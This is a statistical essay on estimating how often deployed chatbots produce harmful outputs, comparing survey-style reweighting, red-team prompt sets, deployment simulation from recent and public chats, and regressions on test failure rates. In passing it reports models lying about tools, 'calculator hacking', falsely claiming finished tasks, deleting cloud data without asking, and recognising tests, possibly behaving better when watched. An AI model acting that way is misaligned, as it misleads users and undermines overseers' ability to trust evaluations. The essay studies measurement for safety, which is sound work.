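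The team that ran the US Facebook survey objected to an early version of this criticism in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They accepted that the survey overstated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect changes and compare places. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer, to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did. Those samples are far smaller than 250,000 but far larger than 10, which is too few people to rank 50 states.

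The two sides also disagree about trends. Bradley and colleagues point out that the large surveys' errors grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May, so both surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccination. Reinhart and Tibshirani reply that errors can grow even when people's willingness to respond stays the same. In their example, half the population is half as likely as the rest to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer, so the survey's figure is always 1.2 times the true one. When true coverage rises from 7.5% to 60%, the survey's figure rises from 9% to 72%, and its error grows from 1.5 points to 12.

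In that example, the survey overstates the rise in percentage points but gets the proportional change exactly right, so both sides are partly correct. Yang and colleagues calculated that in the United States, the Facebook survey's median effective sample size was 15 for the level of vaccination and about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next.

Reports of rare harms track proportional changes in those harms while the selection ratio stays constant, but selection can shift. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, von Glasenapp (2025) checked German surveys from 2021 and 2022 against vaccination records. Among adults under 60, seven of the eight surveys that began by June 2021 understated vaccination, typically by less than 3 percentage points. Of the 26 later surveys, 23 overstated it, typically by about 11 points. Comparing a typical early survey with a typical later one would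 therefore have exaggerated the rise in vaccination by about 13 points. The reversal is partly due to differences in method between the surveys, but von Glasenapp also suspects that the causes of error shifted once everyone could get the vaccine. Weighting reduced the average error in this age group only from 11 points to 9.

Selection can also change from year to year in the same survey. In *The Utility of a Random Forest Propensity Adjustment*, Jackson, Hasanbasri and colleagues (2022) studied an annual poll of newspaper readership that combined a random sample with opt-in panels. In 2019, readers of one Sunday newspaper were about as likely as otherwise similar non-readers to be in the opt-in part. In 2020, their odds were about 1.8 times as high, though the pollsters had given the panel companies the same instructions. For a rare outcome, such a shift would nearly double the weighted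 estimate even if the true rate stayed the same.

There was no official readership figure to check the estimates against, and the random sample used as the benchmark changed in 2020 from telephone only to telephone and web. Some of the apparent shift may therefore have come from the change in the benchmark. Jackson and colleagues brought the 2020 estimates much closer to the random sample by adding readership to the propensity model, which they could do only because people in the random sample had answered the same questions.

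### A matched poll of the 2024 election

The Cooperative Election Study interviewed 60,000 American adults around the 2024 presidential election. Its researchers drew a random sample from census data and, for each person in it, picked the most similar member of an opt-in panel run by the polling company YouGov. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) compared the matched members' answers with the election results in each state. It left out the survey's final weights because they use the election result and would hide the error.

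The matched answers missed Donald Trump's share of the vote by about 13 points in a typical state, almost always understating it, and missed Kamala Harris's by about 5. The effective sample sizes for Trump's share ranged from 12 in Vermont to 27 in West Virginia. Having more respondents made little difference, as California had 4,035 respondents but an effective sample size of 13.

These figures probably overstate the selection bias, because the official shares count only votes cast, while about 13% of the poll's respondents chose another candidate, said they wouldn't vote or weren't sure. If Trump won 50% in a state where the poll had him at 37%, leaving out those respondents would raise the poll's figure to about 43% and remove almost half of the error. Selection still seems to account for a good part of the rest, since the poll understated Trump's share across the states even when Chooi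 counted every "not sure" answer as a vote for him.

Chooi then tried a correction that a pollster could have made before election day. It assumes that the data defect correlation, the link between answering the poll and supporting Trump, was the same as in the 2016 edition of the study. Subtracting the implied error reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5, a far bigger improvement than any of Pew's weighting methods achieved. The correction used information about the outcome itself, from an earlier election whose result was known. Chooi warns that it worked because the bias was similar in both years, and may not work in future elections.

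### Applying this to model outputs

A developer has an advantage over a pollster because its logs contain the whole conversation, whereas Mercer and colleagues had only nine covariates per person. Their study suggests choosing covariates closely related to the outcome, as voter registration is to voting. For harmful outputs, these include the judge's flag or whether the user asked for the harmful content, rather than the time of day or the user's country.

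The developer's random sample is also better than a pollster's, because sampling a logged turn doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to take part. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples with three randomly recruited panels on 28 benchmarks in 2021. After the same weighting, the average error was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the random panels. The random panels still overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, presumably because people who agree to join a panel are also more likely to vote. A random sample of turns avoids this problem within the logs it covers, but users who refuse to let the company use their conversations are the nearest equivalent to people who refuse a survey.

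Careless users also distort these estimates less than careless respondents distort surveys. In Pew's opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, which suggests that many of them weren't reading the questions. When a trait is rare, false yes answers can outnumber true ones. According to Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving workers' compensation by 9 points. A user who reports every reply mostly adds reports of harmless replies, but the judge, not the user, decides which replies count as harmful.

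User reports have a worse selection problem than survey panels. People join a panel before they know what it will ask, so joining is related to their answers only through lasting traits such as civic-mindedness, and covariates can capture some of those. Users decide whether to report a reply after reading it, so their decision can depend directly on whether the reply was harmful. Even without this problem, the panels in Pew's 2018 study overstated voting in 2014 by 17 points after the best adjustments, so there is little reason to expect covariates alone to correct an estimate from user reports.

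### Six points and 20 per 100,000

There is no single right way to turn Pew's result into a margin of error for harmful outputs. Adding Pew's 6 percentage points to a true rate of 20 per 100,000 is clearly wrong, because it gives 6,020 per 100,000, about 300 times the true rate.

One alternative is to work out what selection ratio $k$ would produce a 6-point error, and apply the same ratio to the rare harm. The answer depends on how common the original trait was:

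| True share of trait | Survey estimate | Selection ratio $k$ | Estimate when the true rate is 20 per 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 56% | 1.3 | 25 |
| 9% | 15% | 1.8 | 36 |
| 1% | 7% | 7.5 | 149 |

The middle row is a real case. About 9% of US adults have a food allergy, and Pew's opt-in samples in 2021 overstated this by 6 points on average. The other two rows are hypothetical. An average bias of 6 points over 24 questions doesn't correspond to any one value of $k$, because the questions cover traits of very different frequency.

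Another possibility is to assume that the data defect correlation and the share of the population in the sample stay the same for a rarer trait. A survey that is off by 6 points on a trait that half the population has would then be off by about 170 per 100,000 on a trait that 20 per 100,000 have, giving an estimate of 190. But Reinhart and Tibshirani show that this correlation depends on how common the trait is as well as on who responds, and they warn against comparing it between surveys that measure different things.

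For the same reason, Chooi's correction would fail on the invented week. After weighting by topic, with $k$ at 20, the reports give a rate of 396 per 100,000, and the exact data defect correlation is 0.00883. Even if the developer knew that correlation, Chooi's formula would subtract 1,669 and leave a rate of about minus 1,270 per 100,000. The formula takes the standard deviation of the outcome from the sample. This causes little error in an election, because the standard deviation is 0.48 when a candidate has 37% and 0.50 when the candidate has 50%. For a rare harm that the reports overstate twentyfold, the sample's standard deviation is more than four times too large.

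A developer who wants to reuse an earlier week's results should therefore carry over the selection ratio. Dividing 396 by 20 gives 19.8, which is very close to the truth. This works if the developer measured the ratio with labelled random turns in the earlier week and users still report in the same way.

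## Red-team prompts and public chats, answered afresh by the model

User reports overrepresent harmful replies because people read a reply before deciding whether to report it. If a developer keeps only the prompt and has the model answer it again, the new answer can't have affected whether the prompt was collected, because the collector couldn't have seen it. This works with reported conversations, red-team prompts and public chats, even chats with a different model. But the collected prompts may look very little like real traffic, and the developer still has to adjust for that.

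### Choosing the prompt before the answer exists

A chatbot's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time. Let $t$ be everything the model receives, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and any tool results, and let $\mu(t)$ be the chance that its answer is harmful. A fresh answer depends only on $t$ and on chance. How the prompt got into the collection makes no difference:

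$$P(y=1\mid t,R=1)=P(y=1\mid t)=\mu(t)$$

How and why a prompt was collected does not bias the harm rate measured by running its full text through the model again. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer one time in ten, and users are 20 times as likely to report a harmful answer as a harmless one. About 69% of the reported answers to that prompt will be harmful. If the developer discards those answers and runs the prompt again many times, about 10% of the new answers will be harmful, which is the true rate for that prompt.

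The collection is still unrepresentative after the model answers its prompts afresh. Users are more likely to report conversations in which the model tends to produce harmful outputs, and testers look for such conversations, so the average of $\mu(t)$ is higher in the collection than in traffic. But this difference comes from the prompts, which the developer can compare with those in a random sample of traffic without any harm labels.

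### What a few covariates leave out

The equality above usually fails when the developer replaces the full text with a few covariates. In the invented week, suppose that 1% of sensitive prompts are attacks, which people wrote to break the model, and that the model answers 5% of those harmfully. A red team collects 10,000 prompts, nearly all of them attacks:

| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic | Red-team prompts | Harmful per 100,000 answers |
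|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive, attack | 0.1% | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Sensitive, other | 9.9% | 990 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary | 90% | 10 | 11.1 |

These rates match those in the original example, with 100 harmful turns per 100,000 on sensitive topics and 20 per 100,000 overall. But in the red team's set, the model gives harmful answers to about 4.5% of sensitive prompts. Weighting by topic gives an overall estimate of 461 per 100,000. Among sensitive prompts, the selection ratio $k$ is about 47, even though nobody saw the answers before choosing the prompts.

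Recording whether each prompt is an attack would fix this example, but real prompts can't be grouped so neatly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Grok-3 to write 25 rewordings of harmful queries. Rewording a query while keeping its meaning could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Two prompts can therefore have the same topic, language, length and intent but very different values of $\mu(t)$.

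Training can create a similar gap. If a developer trains a model to refuse a set of red-team prompts, the model may refuse those prompts more reliably than similar ones it hasn't seen. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of attacks for GPT-6 Astra from an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

### The density ratio

Red-team prompts have no propensity scores, because testers never drew them from traffic. The developer can instead compare how common each kind of prompt is in the two sets. Let $p_T(x)$ be the density of prompts with covariates $x$ in traffic, and $p_S(x)$ their density in the collection. For discrete covariates such as topic, these are simply shares. The density ratio and the resulting prevalence are

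$$r(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)},\qquad \theta=\mathbb{E}_S[r(x)\,y]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_S$ is an average over the collection. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use this ratio to predict how well a medical risk model will work in a new hospital. They assume that outcomes have the same relationship to the covariates in both places, and that the ratio never exceeds some finite limit. For chatbots, the limit means that every kind of prompt in traffic must also be reasonably common in the collection.

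A classifier can estimate the ratio. The developer pools $n_S$ collected prompts with $n_T$ prompts from the random sample, and trains the classifier to estimate $g(x)$, the chance that a prompt came from traffic. Then

$$r(x)=\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}\times\frac{n_S}{n_T}$$

The last factor cancels the effect of the two sample sizes, a correction that the unweighted pooling described earlier lacked.

With the three kinds of prompt in the red-team example, the ratios range from 1/900 to 900:

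| Kind of prompt | Density ratio | Expected harmful answers | Each adds to the estimate, per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive, attack | 0.0011 | 450 | 0.011 |
| Sensitive, other | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 900 | 0.0011 | 9,000 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives contributions of 5, 5 and 10, which add up to the correct rate of 20. But about nine in ten red-team sets like this one would give an estimate of 5 or 15. Roughly one set in 900 would contain a harmful answer to an ordinary prompt and give an estimate above 9,000.

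The variance is approximately $\mathbb{E}_S[r(x)^2y]/n$, where $n$ is the number of collected prompts. Because the ratio $r(x)$ is squared, a ratio of 900 counts as 810,000. The standard error is about 300 per 100,000, or 15 times the true rate. Labelling 22 random turns would give the same standard error as all 10,000 red-team prompts. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), which reweights test scores to match a deployment profile, also has to square the ratios to find the adjustment with the lowest variance.

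Capping the weights reduces the variance but introduces bias. With a cap of 50, the standard error falls to about 120. Ordinary prompts then make up a third of the weighted set instead of 90%, and the average estimate rises to about 70.

Sampling thousands of answers to each of the ten ordinary prompts would measure their harm rates precisely, but those ten prompts have to represent 9,000,000 turns. If all the harm on ordinary topics comes from one prompt in a thousand, a set of ten will include none of those prompts 99% of the time.

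A doubly robust estimator doesn't help much here either, since its outcome model would have to estimate ordinary harm from the same ten prompts. Ulichney and Coston found that their version had the least bias in simulations when density ratios became unstable. But all the methods they tested became increasingly biased when an unrecorded variable affected both labelling and outcomes, or when the relationship between covariates and outcomes differed in the new setting.

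These problems remain even when the ratios are exact. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) collects failures from an altered version of a model that fails unusually often, and can weight each failure by the ratio of the two versions' probabilities of writing that answer. These ratios can be computed exactly because language models assign a probability to every answer. The weighted estimate still has a large variance when a few failures have most of the total weight, and it can miss failures that the altered version rarely writes. The paper therefore reports a different estimate and uses the weighted one as a check.

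The selection of prompts is ignorable only if the developer adjusts for detailed covariates, but the more detail the developer includes, the less the two sets overlap. With topic alone, the largest ratio in the example is 900 and the estimate is 461. With the full text, almost no prompt occurs in both sets, so there is almost nothing to reweight.

OpenAI's research on whether models can recognise tests suggests that test conversations may overlap little with real traffic. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole conversations, including the answers, as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of conversations from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations. At 98.9%, only 11 of every 1,000 test conversations look like real use, and those 11 would have to represent almost 95% of traffic, each with a weight of about 86. At 100%, no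 test conversations look like real use, so no weights could make them represent that traffic. Many of these tests were coding or mathematics problems, and the classifier relied largely on obvious features such as exam-style questions, so red-team prompts that imitate ordinary users may overlap more with traffic.

### Replaying recent conversations

Williams and colleagues take their prompts from recent traffic, so they don't need to estimate a density ratio. They call the method deployment simulation. To forecast how a new model will behave, they sample user messages uniformly from conversations with the previous model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete the rest. The new model then writes the next reply, and a judge labels it. The forecast is the unweighted share of replies labeled harmful. After the release, they run the same judge on real traffic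 to check the forecast.

The notation 5.4→5.2 means GPT-5.4 answering prompts from GPT-5.2's traffic. Each conversation still contains GPT-5.2's earlier replies, and the simulation stops after one new reply, so it can't show how users would react to the new model over a whole conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

They measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the actual rate by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by a factor of 1.5. Zero counts would make the error infinite, so they estimate each rate as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$ for $K$ harmful replies out of $N$.

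According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across its forecasts for the GPT-5 series was a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

The forecasts have to beat the simple assumption that rates will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did so in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It was most useful when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories. For example, the rate at which the model lied about its tools rose from 65 to 206.8 per 100,000, close to the forecast of 198.2. The rate of fabricated facts rose from 267.7 to 322.3, while the forecast was a fall to 127.2. The researchers improved their pipeline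 after the release, then fixed these forecasts before looking at the production results. Deployment simulation also beat forecasts from OpenAI's sets of hard prompts in six of nine categories.

### When the simulated environment is wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the prompts have changed since the previous model's deployment, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the new model will run. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by having GPT-5.4 also answer prompts from its own traffic, after its release. Writing $r(5.4)$ for its production rate, we have

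$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{prompts}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}$$

The two errors can cancel. If the older prompts double the estimate and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right.

The environment caused most of the error in the worst cases. The largest error was for the "calculator hacking" described earlier, where the production rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. With a perfect environment, the prompts would have made forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5, so the environment must have made this forecast at least eight times too low.

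The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the production version, a mismatch they have since fixed. Reweighting can't correct this kind of error, because the model receives the right prompts but answers them differently than it would in production. This violates Ulichney and Coston's assumption about outcomes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the same warning about later forecasts. When GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own traffic, its rates differed from those in production, and OpenAI says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. Removing personal details from conversations may also have led the judge, which sees the altered conversation, to wrongly flag facts as fabricated.

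If the environment caused the same proportional error for every model, a developer could measure the error on the current model and use it to correct the forecast for the next one. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.2's production rate was 56.0. Multiplying 36.5 by 56.0/37.6 gives 54, which is much closer than the original forecast to GPT-5.4's production rate of 63.4. But applying the same correction to all nine disallowed-content categories with published figures for both models improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged. The geometric mean of the errors falls only from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39, so the error on one model doesn't reliably predict the error on the next.

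### Prompts from WildChat

Researchers outside the company can't sample its traffic, but they can run the same simulation on public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 randomly selected conversations from WildChat, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to every conversation, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production.

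The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent production prompts. In most categories, the average error was below a factor of 3. An outside researcher could therefore usually distinguish a misbehaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 turns from one that occurs in 200, but often not from one that occurs in 10. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in production, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

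Sheahan and Carroll report larger errors in a companion blog post because they also included two older models, o3 and GPT-5. Their list of categories is slightly different too. Both publications give average errors for misalignment, such as deceiving the user, depending on whether the judge could read the model's private reasoning:

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---:|---:|
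| Models tested | 3 | 5 |
| Categories tracked | 20 | 19 |
| Average misalignment error, judge sees reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Average misalignment error, judge doesn't see reasoning | 3.1× | 4.0× |

If the three shared models had about the same errors in both analyses, the errors for o3 and GPT-5 must have averaged between 5 and 6 times. Errors also varied widely around the averages, with the blog post's 95% range extending to about 11 times. Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning, so the last row is closer to what they could achieve, though the difference for the three models in the paper was not statistically significant.

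The paper and the blog post also compare WildChat with different baselines from production prompts. In the paper, WildChat's average error is about 1.4 times the error for the previous model's traffic. In the blog post, it is 1.86 times the error for simulations that used each model's own traffic. The second baseline is harder to match because it removes any change in prompts between deployments.

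Sheahan and Carroll report that forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger in the six categories they consider most relevant to agents than in the others. These six include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The figure of 37 probably comes from averaging raw ratios, where a few forecasts near zero can dominate. It can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6 in the table, because six of the eight misalignment categories are agentic and no error can be below 1, so an ordinary average across all eight would be at least 28. Agentic categories are clearly harder to forecast from WildChat, but a typical forecast for them isn't necessarily wrong by a factor of 37.

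WildChat is a poor source for these categories because it consists mostly of short conversations without tools, but some failures that depend on tools still showed up. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared in GPT-5.1, long after people wrote the WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.1 did it at similar rates on those prompts and in production.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The researchers suggest that both tests may mostly detect common failures, such as making things up, rather than the serious misalignment that Petri was built to find. Agreement between two tests is also weaker evidence than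 agreement with production rates, which they had only for OpenAI's models.

### What weighting could add

OpenAI did not reweight the WildChat conversations to match its traffic. The average error of 2.44 times therefore shows how accurate estimates from unadjusted public prompts can be, and doesn't test any of the adjustment methods in the earlier sections.

Weighting by conversation length might help. About 67% of conversations in the WildChat sample have two user turns or fewer. Suppose that only half of production conversations are that short, and that a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 short conversations and 40 of every 100,000 longer ones. The raw WildChat rate would be about 20 per 100,000 and the production rate 25. Weighting by length would remove this error if the model misbehaves equally often in WildChat and production conversations of similar length.

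An outside researcher would need only the share of production traffic in each length group, which a company could publish without releasing any conversations. The same is true of topic and language.

However, even ideal weights would probably not bring the average error of WildChat forecasts much below a factor of 1.75. Forecasts from recent production prompts had that much error, partly because the environment was simulated, and WildChat forecasts have the same problem. Weighting also can't add agentic conversations that WildChat doesn't contain.

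### Coding agents

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result can depend on files or websites that have since changed. An unreleased model with access to the real systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' responses.

To test how realistic the simulation was, they showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated ending of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. That share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

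OpenAI used this approach for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees and had both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol write the final turn of each. OpenAI reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and Sol received 73. These are rates of 63 and 135 per 100,000 tasks. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. The result applies to OpenAI's internal use, since customers' tasks may differ.

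Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the simulated rates will be too low, and Astra's may be lowered more than Sol's. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this check misses any suspicions the models didn't write down. Because the original traffic came from several different models, OpenAI puts more weight on the realism test, in which a judge mistook Astra's simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time.

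## Predicting production rates from test failure rates

A developer can also use past models to learn how test results relate to harm in use, without changing its hard prompts. For each past model, it records the failure rate on a fixed set of hard prompts and the rate of harmful outputs in a random sample of production traffic. It then fits a regression that predicts the production rate from the test failure rate, and applies it to a new model that has been tested but not yet deployed.

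Statisticians also call this calibration, in the same sense as calibrating a thermometer against known temperatures. Unlike calibration weighting, it doesn't weight individual outputs, and the test prompts don't have to resemble traffic. It assumes that the relationship between test failure rates and production rates stays the same from one model to the next. It also needs labelled random samples for the earlier models, so it can provide a forecast before the next sample is available but can't replace random sampling.

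### One line for each kind of harm

OpenAI has published enough data to check this approach. The first section mentioned its hard prompts from real use, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls Challenging Prompts. Williams and colleagues converted failure rates on these prompts into production forecasts, to have something to compare with deployment simulation. For each of nine categories of harm, they fitted

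$$\log q=\alpha\log x+\beta$$

where $x$ is a model's failure rate on the test and $q$ its rate in production. Each line had three points, from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

For violence, which covers graphic depictions of injury, the three models failed 9.1%, 14.5% and 9.1% of the test prompts. Their production rates were 7.7, 11.3 and 11.4 per 100,000 turns. The best-fitting line has a slope $\alpha$ of about 0.4, so doubling the test failure rate raises the predicted production rate by about a third. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the prompts, which gives a predicted rate of 12.1 per 100,000. Its actual production rate was 13.7.

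The table shows all nine forecasts, with errors as factors, as in the previous section. The slopes come from a refit to the published, rounded rates, and this refit closely reproduces the forecasts.

| Category | GPT-5.4 test failures | Slope | Forecast per 100,000 | Production per 100,000 | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.4 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 1.1× |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.2× |
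| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.4 | 47.6 | 63.4 | 1.3× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | −0.6 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 1.5× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 0.4 | 6.6 | 12.3 | 1.9× |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | −1.0 | 53.9 | 110.2 | 2.0× |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.2 | 18.6 | 39.0 | 2.1× |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 11.4 | 16× |
| Extremism | 0.0% | – | 0.1 | 4.6 | over 40× |

The median error is a factor of about 1.9, which would be small enough to tell a common harm from a rare one. But the two worst forecasts are far too low, and a developer who relied on them would have thought these harms had almost disappeared.

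Both of these failures involve test scores of zero. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, such as requests for help with fraud. Zero has no logarithm, so the fit depends on the half-failure that Williams and colleagues add to every count. The forecast of 0.7 implies that the set had about 320 prompts, so the smoothed failure rate is about 0.16%. The earlier models failed between 7.7% and 16.3% of prompts, so the developer would be extending the line to about a fiftieth of the lowest rate used to fit it.

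A single failure would have more than doubled the forecast, to 1.7. But smoothing isn't the main reason the forecast was too low, because even a true failure rate of 0.9%, about the highest compatible with no failures in 320 prompts, would give a forecast of only 3. GPT-5.4 no longer failed any of the test prompts, but its production rate was 11.4, only slightly lower than GPT-5.2's 13.2.

For extremism, every model had a test failure rate of zero, while successive production rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000. After smoothing, the test rates depend only on how many prompts each model answered, so the line doesn't reflect the models' behaviour. The geometric mean of the first three production rates, which ignores the test, is about 0.5. This is also much too low, but closer than the line's prediction of 0.1.

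The negative slopes are just as worrying. Of the three earlier models, GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate on the sexual content test (3.9%) but the highest rate of sexual content in production (88.7 per 100,000). The fitted line therefore predicts less sexual content in production for models that fail the test more often. GPT-5.4 failed more often than all three, so the line forecast a low production rate, but its actual rate was the highest of the four.

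Each line has two parameters fitted to three points, which leaves hardly any information for estimating the uncertainty. The forecast for violence is the most accurate in the table, but its 95% prediction interval runs from about 0.03 to 4,500 per 100,000, assuming normally distributed errors.

### Why no single conversion factor works

The simplest conversion would divide every test failure rate by the same number. GPT-5.4's failure rate on the violence test was about 1,200 times its production rate, but for sexual content the factor was about 60. A separate factor for each category doesn't solve the problem either, because the factors change between models:

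| Test failure rate divided by production rate | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violence | 1,180 | 1,280 | 800 | 1,230 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 370 | 690 | 580 | 0 |
| Hate | 1,030 | 420 | 120 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 78 | 125 | 44 | 61 |

The factor for violence is fairly steady. For hate it fell by almost 90% in two releases.

A constant factor would correspond to a slope of 1 in the regression. To see why the slope can take almost any value, let $\mu_m(g)$ be the chance that model $m$ answers a prompt of kind $g$ harmfully. If prompts of this kind make up a share $s_g$ of the test and $w_g$ of the traffic, then the test failure rate $t_m$ and the prevalence $\theta_m$ are

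$$t_m=\sum_g s_g\,\mu_m(g),\qquad \theta_m=\sum_g w_g\,\mu_m(g)$$

The test failure rate and the production rate both average the model's failure rates on different kinds of prompts, but with very different weights. The two move in proportion if a new model improves equally on every kind of prompt, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

In the previous section's red-team example, attacks contributed 5 of the 20 harmful turns per 100,000, other sensitive prompts another 5 and ordinary prompts the remaining 10. Suppose that the developer's test consists entirely of attacks, and that a new model fails 2.5% of them instead of 5%. The production rate could then be any of these:

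| What else changed in the new model | Test failures | Production per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harm also halved on all other prompts | 2.5% | 10 |
| Nothing | 2.5% | 17.5 |
| Harm rose by half on ordinary prompts | 2.5% | 22.5 |

A regression on past models would reflect the mix of these changes in earlier releases. If developers mostly fix the kinds of prompts in their tests, test failures will fall faster than harm in production, and the slope will be well below 1. Most of the slopes in OpenAI's data are consistent with this explanation, but three models are too few to confirm it.

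Sampling noise also flattens the line. The published violence scores suggest that the set had only about 60 prompts, so the difference between failure rates of 9.1% and 14.5% is about three prompts. When test failure rates are this noisy, a regression tends to underestimate how strongly production rates depend on them. The production rates are noisy too. There were about 200,000 conversations for each of the earlier models, so GPT-5's rate of 2.4 per 100,000 for sexual content involving minors represents about five replies. GPT-5.2 had the same test failure rate, 0.9%, and three times the production rate, but chance might explain part of that difference.

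### When the test itself changes

The line relating test failure rates to production rates needs refitting when a test changes, and OpenAI revises its tests often. GPT-5.1's failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing is 16.3% in the GPT-5.4 system card but 1.0% in the GPT-5.6 card, published four months later. Applying the old line to the new score would put GPT-5.1's production rate at about 3 per 100,000, when the measured rate was 23.6.

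Revisions can also raise a failure rate. GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content involving minors was 0.9% in the data used for the regression and is 5.2% in the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's test scores for the same reason. A developer using this method therefore has to keep the old prompts and production samples, and regrade every earlier model on both with the current grader whenever it changes.

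A test's failure rate can also rise without any increase in harm. GPT-5.5 initially failed 13.2% of the hate prompts, more than twice GPT-5.4's rate. OpenAI found that the higher rate came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. The regression would have predicted more hate in production because of them.

Later results give little reason to think the link has become more reliable. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, failures on the sexual content test fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%, while deployment simulation predicted a 40% increase in the production rate. Failures on the violence test (by then renamed "gore") rose from 20.0% to 29.2%, but the simulation found no statistically significant change. The simulation is itself a forecast, not a measurement of production rates, and it could easily miss a change in such a rare category.

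### Predicting the direction of change

For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a harm will become more or less common. The developer can predict this without a regression by assuming that the production rate will move in the same direction as the test failure rate. Williams and colleagues checked this assumption for nine categories across three releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and compared this method with deployment simulation.

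| Change in production rate | Comparisons | Test correct | Deployment simulation correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| Smaller | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| All | 27 | 16 | 20 |

Guessing would get about half of these right. The test did only slightly better overall, and no better on the large changes, which matter most. Neither method was reliable on small changes, but many of those were probably noise. For example, the rate for self-harm went from 5.6 to 5.5.

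Extremism accounts for three of the test's six misses on large changes. Its test scores stayed at zero, which Williams and colleagues counted as a miss each time. Without extremism, the test was right on seven of ten large changes and the simulation on nine, so the test had some value where it produced any failures. For the release of GPT-5.4 alone, both methods were right on seven of nine.

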